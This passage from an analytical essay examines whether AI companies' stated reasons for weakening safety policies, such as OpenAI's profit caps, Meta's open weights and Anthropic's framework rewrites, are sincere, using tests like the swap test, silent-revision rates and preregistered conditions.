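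The prediction's success does little to show whether OpenAI changed its mind or rationalized its interest, because a company that mainly wanted to make its staff and investors rich would also have needed billions. OpenAI may also have helped make the prediction come true, since its heavy spending on computing pushed rivals to spend more, which raised the cost of keeping up with them. The same 2019 announcement also described how OpenAI expected to stop its investors' interests from taking over, and those expectations are more useful.

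| What OpenAI expected in March 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| It would work out how to make money only after building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) | It began offering its models to developers as a commercial product in June 2020 |
| Later investors would have lower caps on their profits | It announced in 2025 that it would drop the caps |
| Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit | The nonprofit would hold shares instead, worth over $100 billion by OpenAI's estimate |

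All of these expectations failed in a way that suited the company or its investors. But the last two failed because of the same restructuring, so they count as little more than one piece of evidence. OpenAI had called the first expectation a hope, and had warned that it might change its arrangements "as the world changes". The shares could also turn out to be worth more to the nonprofit than its claim on distant profits. And in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) promised that the nonprofit would keep control of the company, after a December 2024 plan to make the for-profit a standalone company had put that control in doubt.

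The stated reason can also explain the restructuring. In a December 2024 passage that DeLong quotes, OpenAI wrote that it again needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted conventional shares. Investors in the $6.6 billion round could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't reorganize within two years. If they would have done so, the need for capital caused the change, as OpenAI claimed.

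Altman gave another reason in 2025. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* quotes him as saying that the caps "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". OpenAI did have many strong competitors by then, but that is a weak reason for removing the caps, because competition makes enormous profits less likely and a cap costs investors nothing unless profits exceed it.

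### Meta's case for open models

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published the letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model. He expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025, and he expected most developers to start using mainly open models. He also argued that openness wouldn't hurt Meta's revenue, because selling access to models wasn't its business.

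Zuckerberg was wrong about Meta's models but partly right about open models in general. Llama 4, released in April 2025, didn't lead the industry. Meta formed a costly new team that year to get back into the race, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Open models from other companies did better. By August 2026 the best Chinese ones performed about as well as top American systems, though the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still closed.

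| Meta model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Open, under Meta's own license |
| Llama 4 (Scout and Maverick) | April 2025 | Open, under Meta's own license |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license |

Zuckerberg's remark about revenue implied that Meta might stop giving models away if it started selling them, and that is roughly what happened. *Meta releases Muse Glimmer AI to challenge closed superintelligence models* (Shah, 2026) describes the company's focus before Glimmer as "paid, proprietary models". Zuckerberg had stated the commercial reason openly, so it can't be called a pretext. But readers who took the letter as a lasting commitment to openness should have noticed that part of the argument depended on Meta's business model.

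Mark Zuckerberg also gave a safety reason in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. If safety was the reason for keeping Muse Spark closed, Meta would be expected to release the model's weights only after learning that this was safe enough. If the reason was money, Meta would be expected to release them once it could no longer earn much by keeping them closed.

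Muse Glimmer doesn't help decide between these explanations. It has 30 billion parameters, runs on a single consumer graphics card and is much smaller than rivals' leading models, so giving it away was both safer and cheaper. Meta's plan to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the larger model on which Glimmer is based, could be better evidence. Shah's list of recent security worries includes an accidental exposure of Muse Spark 1.1 to the internet during testing, so an outsider would want to know what had reassured Meta about Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg did promise to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases.

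By August 2026 he was arguing that it is safer for the public to have advanced AI than for a few large companies to control it. If that belief guides Meta, the company should release the weights of its strongest models even when it could charge for them. An outsider could test this by predicting, for example, that Meta will release the weights of its next flagship within six months of launch. Shah reports only that Meta will "eventually" release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which nobody can score without a deadline.

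### When a prediction misleads

A prediction can come true even if the stated reason didn't drive the company's decision. A company that dropped a safety test, for example, might have dropped it just as quickly if researchers had praised it. A false prediction may also be an honest mistake. OpenAI admitted in 2019 that it wasn't sure withholding GPT-2 was the right decision, so if nobody had misused the model, that wouldn't have shown that OpenAI was insincere.

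Companies often say that a safety rule is pointless because their rivals will race anyway. Predictions about rivals also matter to Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its RSP. A company that drops a rule because it expects its rivals to race gives them another reason to hurry, and can then cite their hurry as proof that it was right. An outsider can partly avoid this problem by looking at what the rivals had committed to before the announcement, such as chips on order or data centers under construction, though even those commitments may reflect what the rivals expected the company to do.

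### Whether the company revisits its decision

Suppose several laboratories find that the invented company's safety test works. If the company dropped the test because it believed the research against it, it should now consider bringing the test back. If it instead finds a new reason for the same decision, and then another when that one fails too, self-interest becomes the more likely explanation. A new reason isn't always suspicious, since the company may have learned something else. The outsider should ask whether the new reason would have been enough to justify the original decision.

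OpenAI did revisit its decision about GPT-2. It had promised to discuss the strategy again after six months, and in August 2019 it said that malicious use of the second-largest version or findings from a partner could change its plan to release the full model. It then found no strong evidence of misuse and released the model. But the Middlebury propaganda study arguably produced the kind of finding that could have changed the plan.

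OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* also cites a survey in which people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next size down. It concludes that the extra risk seemed low. The version OpenAI had released in May scored 6.07. A company that compares each model only with the one before it can take a large risk in steps that each look small.

OpenAI also changed its mind about how people would misuse GPT-3. It had limited the length of the model's output because it feared long propaganda articles, but it found in a pilot study that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules. It came to believe short posts could be the greater risk. The study was part of OpenAI's work with customers on allowing longer texts, so the finding was also convenient for the company.

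In 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 rather than publishing its weights, despite the good outcome with GPT-2. GPT-3 was much more capable, so the experience with GPT-2 may not have been a good guide to GPT-3's dangers, and OpenAI could watch for misuse more easily if every customer had to use its service. OpenAI also had a product to sell by then, which gave it a commercial reason to keep the weights private.

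## Whether the principle is applied when it is inconvenient

A company can also defend a reversal with a general principle. The invented company might justify dropping the safety test by saying that holding back a model achieves nothing once a comparable one is available elsewhere. Suppose a second rival then publishes the weights of a model as strong as the company's own. By the same reasoning, keeping the company's weights secret no longer protects anyone, yet the company still tells the public that it keeps them secret for safety. This is selective invocation, which means citing a general principle when it supports the decision one wants and ignoring it when it doesn't.

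People who believe a principle should apply it wherever it is relevant, so applying it only when it is convenient is evidence of self-interest. But this evidence can't distinguish motivated reasoning from pretext. People who only need a justification can stop at the first principle that fits, and if Kunda is right about how they search their memories, they may not notice that they stopped.

### How to run the test

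1. State the principle in general form, leaving out the company's name and the decision it was defending.
2. List every recent decision the principle bears on, including those where the company never mentioned it. Ideally, someone who doesn't know which decisions were profitable should judge which ones belong on the list.
3. Note whether applying the principle would have made or cost the company money each time, and whether the company applied it.
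4. Check whether profit predicts the company's use of the principle better than relevance does.

Suppose the list for the invented company has twelve decisions, and the principle is equally relevant to all of them.

| Decisions (invented numbers) | Company applied the principle | Company ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Applying it was profitable | 5 | 1 |
| Applying it was costly | 1 | 5 |

If profit had no bearing on when the company applied the principle, at least five of the six applications would fall in the profitable row only about 4% of the time. Real lists are usually shorter, and the decisions on them are rarely equally relevant. A critic can also cheat at the first step by overstating the principle. It is much easier to catch the company contradicting "Holding back a model never achieves anything" than contradicting what it actually said.

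### The swap test

A quicker check is whether the company would accept the same argument from a rival. If the invented company had criticized a competitor a year earlier for dropping the same test and citing similar research, it would have to explain what was different this time. Courts make a related comparison when an employer treats similar workers differently.

The usual answer is that the company is more careful than its rival. This may be true, but every company can say it about itself, so it should count only if outsiders can check it. Passing the swap test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a company that wants to drop a costly test may be glad to see its rivals drop it too.

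### Experiments on convenient principles

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions. Participants favored candidates because of their sex or race, sometimes preferring their own group and sometimes the other. They justified their choices by inflating the importance of whatever qualifications the preferred candidate had. In one study, men chose between two applicants for a construction company job, one with more education and the other with more experience. They tended to value education less when the better-educated applicant was a woman.

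Education and experience are both legitimate reasons to hire someone, so each decision looked fair, even to the person who made it. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared decisions in which the man and the woman had swapped qualifications. Evaluators would have found it harder to cheat if they had to rank the qualifications before seeing the candidates.

In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) looked for the same behavior in moral judgments. They asked people whether it is right to sacrifice an innocent person to save a larger number, and varied who would die. In a preliminary survey of 238 students, 87% said that a victim's race shouldn't affect such a judgment, and 87% said the same of nationality.

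| Study | Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 88 students | Whether the man pushed in front of a trolley to save 100 musicians had a stereotypically Black or White name | Liberals endorsed the sacrifice more when the name was White |
| 1b | 176 students and members of the public | The name of an injured man thrown off an overloaded lifeboat | Same result |
| 2 | 38 students | Which version of the trolley story they read first | Liberals endorsed sacrifice more, in both versions, if the first victim had the White name |
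| 3 | 144 students | Whether a military attack in Iraq killed Iraqi or American civilians | Conservatives endorsed the attack more when it killed Iraqis |
| 4 | 92 students | Whether a word puzzle had primed them with patriotism or multiculturalism | Support for an attack that killed Iraqis averaged 4.17 out of 7 after patriotic words and 3.59 after multicultural ones |

Conservatives showed no reliable bias in the first three studies, and liberals showed none in the Iraq study in the fourth row, so people on each side applied the principle inconsistently only where their own politics gave them a reason to. They didn't seem to know they were doing it. In Study 1b, 92% of the members of the public said they would not have answered differently if the victim had been of another race.

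Study 2 is the closest to a swap test, because each student judged both versions. Their answers to the two were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), and 24 of the 38 students answered identically both times. But they were consistent because they carried their first answer over to the second story, along with any bias in it. A company could likewise adopt a principle because it is convenient, then apply it to its rivals to avoid looking foolish. An outsider learns more from what the company said about an argument before it needed that argument.

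The evidence is weaker than five studies might suggest. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there is no real effect, and by convention it should be below 0.05. Four of the five main results had p-values between 0.03 and 0.05, and groups of small studies that barely meet the threshold often fail when repeated. Study 4 was the only one to vary the participants' motive, but it deserves particular caution because priming experiments have a poor replication record. The others compared liberals with conservatives, who differ in much besides what they want to be true.

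### When a difference explains the inconsistency

Inconsistency shows bias only if no stated difference between the cases explains it, because principles have exceptions and can conflict with one another. The students' inconsistency was hard to excuse because they had agreed beforehand that race was irrelevant. Outsiders seldom have a company's agreement about what is relevant.

Amodei had warned for years about the dangers of an AI race, and he also supports export controls meant to keep the United States ahead of China. When ChinaTalk asked him how he had reached that view, he answered that the two positions "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about the two countries being equally matched. If a race between equals is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, he can consistently oppose racing and support controls that widen the lead.

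An outsider can test a stated difference by treating it as a principle too. If close races are the problem, Amodei should also worry about American companies that are only a few months apart. He does, since he wants a law that would slow all of them down. If he had welcomed a close race among them, his explanation would have looked made up for export controls.

The same test applies when a company has competing principles. It may honestly publish some research because it values openness and withhold other research because it values security. But if it chooses openness whenever secrecy would be expensive, and security whenever it has something to sell, it is choosing according to its interest.

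### Sam Altman on surplus computing power

In February 2023 Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on how OpenAI hoped to make the arrival of AGI safe. He argued that it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because an earlier start would probably mean a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". A compute overhang is computing power that developers could use for AI but haven't yet.

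If the world's supply of AI chips grows tenfold while nobody trains a larger model, the first developer to resume can jump straight to a model trained with ten times the computing power. Nobody will have seen the problems that the sizes in between would have revealed. If developers had trained larger models as the chips arrived, they would have met those problems one at a time. This argument therefore supported building powerful AI without delay, as OpenAI was already doing.

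A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a project to expand the world's chip-making capacity that might require as much as $7 trillion. That month, Altman wrote on X that the world needed more chip factories, energy and data centers than people were planning to build. He gave economic competitiveness as a reason and didn't mention the overhang.

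His best defense is that an overhang consists of *unused* computing power. AI companies were short of chips at the time, and OpenAI would have used new ones immediately. The essay also contained no objection to making chips. It suggested that leading developers might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models, but such an agreement could work regardless of how many chips there were.

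This defense is only partly convincing. Chips that are answering customers' questions are in use, but a company that discovers a better training method can switch many of them to training. The discovery would then lead to a larger jump than it would with fewer chips. Altman's argument for moving early also assumed that computing power would accumulate in the meantime, and he was now trying to make it accumulate faster. Anyone who wants to hurry because of a large stock of chips also has a reason to hesitate before enlarging it.

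The two positions can be reconciled, but Altman's silence about the overhang in 2024 still counts slightly against him. Suppose there was an 80% chance he would be silent if he had used the argument only because it was convenient, and a 50% chance if he still believed it, since few people discuss sudden AI progress in a short post about factories. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6 in favor of self-interest. Records of OpenAI's planning would be far better evidence, because someone who believed the argument would probably have asked how trillions of dollars' worth of chips would affect the speed of progress.

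### Anthropic on second place

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Anthropic said afterwards that "you can't do safety from second place", and Calvin later included the remark in his list of complaints. Mowshowitz reproduces the list but doesn't identify the speaker or say whose second place the remark was about.

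If the principle was about companies, it was that a developer has to lead the field to make AI safer. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei defended a weaker claim, that the forces by which one company raises the whole industry's standards are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". This is weaker because several companies can be at the frontier at once, and a company behind it could still raise standards, though less effectively. By November 30, in Mowshowitz's reading of the second essay on pacing, Amodei was admitting that a company can raise standards from second place or joint first.

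The simplest defense is that somebody at Anthropic exaggerated. Amodei had already conceded in October that the remark could have been handled better. The remark may also have been about countries rather than companies, since the signing took place at the White House. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Amodei urged democracies in a September essay to keep a lead over China "as large as possible". Someone can think the United States has to stay ahead of China without thinking the same about Anthropic and OpenAI.

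Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes Anthropic's belief that leading on safety requires building advanced models, so the company didn't invent the general idea for its stock market listing. But at least two people who discussed Anthropic's plans with its leaders in its early years say they came away thinking it would release only second-best models. If they understood correctly, Anthropic thought it could work on safety from second place at a time when it wasn't in first. They may have misunderstood, or Anthropic may have learned from experience that influence depends on rank. Amodei calls the importance of being at the frontier a lesson he has "learned repeatedly".

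Listing the decisions the principle applies to helps less here than it did with Altman. A company's investors nearly always want it to stay ahead anyway, so a principle of staying ahead is rarely inconvenient to apply. Anthropic did risk its lead when it delayed Mythos and, later, the training of its next model. Those decisions suggest that it didn't treat being first as an absolute requirement, despite what its spokesperson said.

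The swap test is more revealing. OpenAI could say that it can't do safety from second place and must therefore overtake Anthropic. Google could say the same about both of them. They can't all be first, and if they all accept the principle, none of them can slow down. Anthropic would presumably answer that it matters who leads. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* quotes a June post in which the company warned that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically".

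That difference is relevant, but it changes the principle to one under which the most cautious developer should lead, so Anthropic should be willing to fall behind a rival that proves more cautious. Mint also quotes Amodei's hope that Anthropic will become "the pre-eminent company" so that it can "pull the ecosystem along with us". An outsider would want to know what evidence about a rival's safety practices would persuade Amodei to let that company lead instead.

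His proposals for legislation may eventually provide a test. They include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop more advanced models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Such a rule favors the company in the lead, so if OpenAI or Google pulls clearly ahead before Congress votes, Anthropic will have to decide whether it still supports the wait.

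## Whether the change was announced or made silently

If Anthropic stopped supporting the wait, it could explain why, or it could leave the wait out of its next draft bill without saying so. Its choice would be evidence about its reasons. A company whose mind was changed by evidence can expect that evidence to persuade others too, so it has a reason to publish it. A company that expects critics to discredit its reasons has a motive to keep quiet.

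Silence about a small change is weak evidence, because no company announces every edit. A company driven by interest might leave a loosened footnote out of its announcement 80% of the time, and one that had changed its mind 70% of the time, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 (all numbers here are invented). For a change to a famous promise, the figures might be 60% and 20%, a ratio of 3, since an honest company would realize that its readers cared. Even then, an honest company may stay silent because its evidence is too sensitive to publish, or because it has watched critics dismiss a rival's honest explanation as an excuse.

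### Measuring silent revisions

Stelling and colleagues found several weakened commitments in Google DeepMind's framework besides the threshold that lost its example of a doubling. The company had named three internal councils that helped govern the framework, but version 3 mentions only an "appropriate governance function". The company had also said it would update its safety cases, which are arguments that a model is safe enough, and now says only that it may. It also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

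*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often AI developers materially change a commitment without identifying the change in their own account of the revision. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and everything the developers had published about each revision. Seven developers had issued more than one labeled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and coded 710 commitments, including new ones. xAI published no account of the revisions in its four pairs, so only the other eight pairs have a silent revision rate.

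Here, a commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, however loosely, from "must" down to "may". A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, the threshold or event that triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what has to happen after a given result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a commitment at the same strength or changing an example without changing the rule is not.

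For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change was announced. If the company mentioned the commitment, or a recognizable group of commitments, without giving the direction or substance of the change, the change was partially announced. Otherwise it was silent. The strict rate treats partial announcements as silence, and the lenient rate doesn't:

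strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rewrite that dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, made 86 material changes to version 2.2. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The silent changes were therefore 31% of the total, or 67% if partially announced changes are counted as silent.

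In its account of the rewrite, which ran to more than 14,000 words, Anthropic announced that it was loosening its unilateral commitments but didn't mention dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its basic set. Anthropic only partly announced other changes, including one to the rule for reassessing models. Version 2.2 had called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the computing power behind a model, or after six months of further improvements. Anthropic announced a new schedule of risk reports without saying that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

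The rate gives every change the same weight, so Anthropic scores badly even though readers of its account would have learned about the most important change. Anthropic disclosed less about an earlier change. In its first policy, it committed to pausing or delaying models whenever its ability to scale them outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures. In the October 2024 version, it said it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account, although version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training in some circumstances.

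### What the rates show

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
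| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. With these included, the 230 make up just under half of all changes.

Companies were also less clear about weakenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies therefore left out weakenings and strengthenings entirely about equally often, and the strict gap reflects how clearly they described the changes they mentioned, rather than a tendency to keep quiet about changes they couldn't defend. Google DeepMind, for example, reported that it had "sharpened" its capability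 thresholds, although one of them no longer included numbers. Meta wrote more plainly in its change log that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

Longer accounts helped little. On the strict reading, companies that listed their changes left 61% of them silent and companies that described them in prose left 70%, but with only eight pairs, that gap could be due to chance. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, does better almost by definition, though readers still have to work out which edits matter. Anthropic published one for version 3.1 of the RSP, and it showed all five material changes. Anthropic's written summaries alone would have left two of the five silent on the strict reading.

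### Why companies leave changes out

One explanation for unannounced changes comes from research on organizations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the idea of structural secrecy to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. In a specialized organization, no department sees everything the others have changed. The people who write a changelog know which changes they intended, and the rest can go unrecorded without anyone hiding them. This would explain why companies so often group changes under vague descriptions, but not why they would be vaguer about changes that weaken a policy.

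An organization decouples when the formal structure it displays to outsiders differs from what it does in practice. We would expect such an organization to publicize the safeguards it adds and say less about those it loosens. Zhu thinks the results fit decoupling better, but draws no conclusion about intent, because the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new measures. An outsider also can't use the 70% and 52% as a likelihood ratio, because they are rates for weakenings and strengthenings, not for companies driven by interest and companies that changed their minds.

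The figures are also less certain than they look. Zhu is the study's only author, and no other human coded the changes independently. The other coders were all versions of Claude, which Anthropic makes, and two of the eight pairs are Anthropic's. Two of these models checked a sample. Their agreement with Zhu on whether the company had announced a change was only 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

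Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced. When Zhu reexamined the disputed cases from an earlier check, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. We can therefore be more confident that companies fail to describe most changes clearly than about how many they never mention. But the strict rate falls to 49% if we count sections of a framework instead of single commitments. Nobody has measured other regulated industries this way, so we don't know whether AI companies are unusually bad at describing their revisions.

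### OpenAI's ban on military use

Companies also revise policies outside their safety frameworks. Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. OpenAI rewrote the page that day and removed the ban, but still told users not to harm people, for example by developing or using weapons. In the changelog of *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI says only that it updated the policies that day "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance." Under Zhu's rules, a line this general would count as silence.

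According to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, the edit went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept reported it two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told the reporters that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. He declined to say whether the new ban on harm covered all military use. In a later email, he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

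On January 16, six days after the edit, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, gave a fuller explanation in an interview for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). She said many people had thought the "blanket prohibition on military" use ruled out projects OpenAI would like to see. OpenAI was already working with DARPA and had held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. She said the company still banned using its technology to develop weapons, destroy property or harm people.

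Makanju's explanation is better than the first one because a wish to work with the Pentagon explains why OpenAI would delete a three-word ban, which a wish for simpler rules doesn't. OpenAI may also have learned something, if it had seen the ban get in the way of work that few people would object to. But DARPA had announced its cybersecurity competition the year before, so OpenAI could have given this reason on January 10. It did so only after reporters started asking. OpenAI may have been careless, since it was rewriting the whole page. Its practice may also have changed before its policy did, since in 2023 it wouldn't tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban.

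OpenAI was more forthcoming in October 2026. It wrote in the same changelog that it was setting out approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses, and it gave a month's notice of the change.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Google announced that it was changing its AI principles but didn't say what it was removing. It had published the principles in 2018, after deciding not to renew a Pentagon contract called Project Maven. They listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. According to Quartz, the list covered technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. Donald Trump had become president again two weeks earlier, and Google's chief executive had attended the inauguration, as Fortune's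 *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted.

In a blog post that day, *Responsible AI*, Google said it was updating its principles because AI was becoming as common as mobile phones, research and experience had deepened its understanding of the risks, and countries were competing for AI leadership. Google argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share their values should build AI that "supports national security". The post did not mention weapons, surveillance or the list.

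Reporters discovered that the list was missing. Tiku and De Vynck, in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, cited an Internet Archive copy of the page that still contained the list the previous Thursday. A Google spokesperson declined to answer their specific questions. When Bloomberg's reporters asked for comment, Google sent them the blog post, according to *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025). A year later, Google (2026) wrote that the update reflected its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" of AI.

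Google published its reasons on the day of the change, so it can't have invented them in response to reporters, as OpenAI might have done. But OpenAI did eventually explain why it had dropped its ban, while Google never connected its reasons to weapons. If Google had concluded that democracies need its help with weapons, the blog post was the obvious place to argue for that, but it only came close to doing so. A deeper understanding of AI in general doesn't explain why Google had to drop this particular promise.

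Google is also less likely to have removed its list by accident, because the list had its own heading and had stood for almost seven years. In Google's defense, it still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which covers part of the old list.

### How outsiders find the edits

Reporters could check Google's deletion because somebody had kept the old page. Companies don't always keep old pages themselves. Wang, Huang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of company documents for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) and complained that companies often remove documents from their websites or bury important ones several layers deep. Zhu had to get fourteen files from the Internet Archive. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced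 ones.

Version numbers don't reliably show whether a framework has changed. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced its framework with an altered file without giving it a new version label. Most of the changes were trivial, such as a corrected spelling. But in March 2025 Meta deleted a few words from its framework and still labeled it version 1.1. The framework had applied to models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones, and after the deletion it applied only to models that exceed them.

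An outsider should therefore save dated copies and compare the texts. She should also list the changes herself before she reads the company's account, which will otherwise direct her attention to the changes the company wants to talk about.

### What the law now requires

Zhu describes rules in California and the European Union on how AI companies revise their safety frameworks. California's SB-53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assess their frameworks at least once a year, add a changelog to each update stating how and why the framework changed, and give the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

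Neither rule requires a company to list every commitment it has changed, so a general line about more flexible safeguards could be enough. In the three pairs that closed before SB-53 took effect in January 2026, 60% of changes were silent on the strict reading, compared with 67% in the five that closed afterwards. Eight pairs are too few to measure the law's effect, but I see no sign in them that companies became clearer.

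Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Readers can do this only if the old texts stay available. Anthropic publishes an itemized changelog for a separate compliance framework, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody can check the changelog against them. The proposed requirement also covers only safety frameworks, so it would probably not have made OpenAI or Google explain their deletions.

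### Why an announced reversal can still be rationalized

People who sincerely reason their way to a convenient conclusion have no reason to hide their argument. An open announcement is therefore better evidence against pretext than against motivated reasoning. It isn't conclusive even against pretext, because a company that knows critics look for explanations can write one.

When Anthropic narrowed its security requirement in May 2025, it published a redline of version 2.2 showing exactly what had changed. That openness doesn't make the timing, just before the release of Claude Opus 4, any less suspicious.

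Disclosure laws will also change what outsiders can infer from an announcement or from silence. When companies could choose whether to justify a revision, a published justification was some evidence that they expected it to withstand criticism. Once the law requires a justification, companies driven by interest will publish one too, so an announcement will be weaker evidence of honesty. Silence will be stronger evidence of interest, because a company that could defend its change would have little reason to break the law.

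## Whether the conditions for changing course were published in advance

A company that explains a change after making it can pick whichever reason fits. It has less freedom if it has already published the conditions under which it would change course. Suppose that a year before a rival's release, a company wrote that it would drop its safety test if two independent laboratories found that the test missed dangerous models. If the company later wants to drop the test, outsiders can check what the laboratories found. If they found no such failure, the company has to break its word openly or argue that its condition was wrong.

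Scientists preregister studies for the same reason. Before they collect data, they publish which outcome they will measure and how they will analyze it, so they can't try a dozen outcomes and report the one that worked. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared 55 large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Medicine changed in other ways over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

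### Hiring a police chief

*Constructed Criteria* (2005), by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, reports three experiments on what happens when people choose hiring standards after learning about the applicant. In the first, participants assessed a man or a woman for the job of police chief. The applicant was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience. Participants also rated how important each quality was for the job. They rated education as more important when the male applicant had it than when he lacked it, but showed no such favoritism toward the woman.

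In the second experiment, the job was a professorship in women's studies, and the bias favored the woman. In the third, Uhlmann and Cohen used the police chief job again and had some participants commit to their hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex. The discrimination disappeared among those participants.

Norton and colleagues had found people redefining merit in much the same way, so that part of the result doesn't depend on one team. The evidence for the remedy is weaker because it comes from a single experiment, run before psychologists routinely preregistered their studies. Attitudes to women in police work may have changed since then, and the participants had nothing to gain from either applicant. A company writes its own conditions and can often anticipate an incentive, so a condition published a month before a launch restricts it much less than one published years earlier.

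### What a usable condition needs

A condition is useful to outsiders only if they can tell whether the company followed it. For that it needs five things.

1. An observable trigger. "If the test proves unreliable" leaves the company to decide what unreliable means.
2. A named judge who decides whether the trigger has occurred, preferably someone who doesn't profit from the answer.
3. A specified response. A company that promises to "review" a rule can review it and do nothing.
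4. A deadline for the judgment and for the response.
5. A public record of whether the condition was met, including the times when it wasn't.

The invented company could have written that it would replace the test before its next release if two of three named universities reported by June 1 that the test missed at least a quarter of the models other tests flagged. Under the same policy, an outside auditor would confirm this publicly within 30 days. This might still be a bad policy, since a quarter may be the wrong threshold, but people could check whether the company had kept to it.

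### Two clauses from OpenAI

OpenAI has published two well-known conditions about its rivals, one that would make it stop racing and one that would let it loosen its safeguards. The first is in its 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety, so it said it would help another suitable project that came close to building AGI first.

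*Preparedness Framework v2*, the safety framework OpenAI published in April 2025, lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival's model reaches either of two capability thresholds without safeguards like OpenAI's. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it could open new routes.

| Requirement | Charter | Preparedness Framework |
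|---|---|---|
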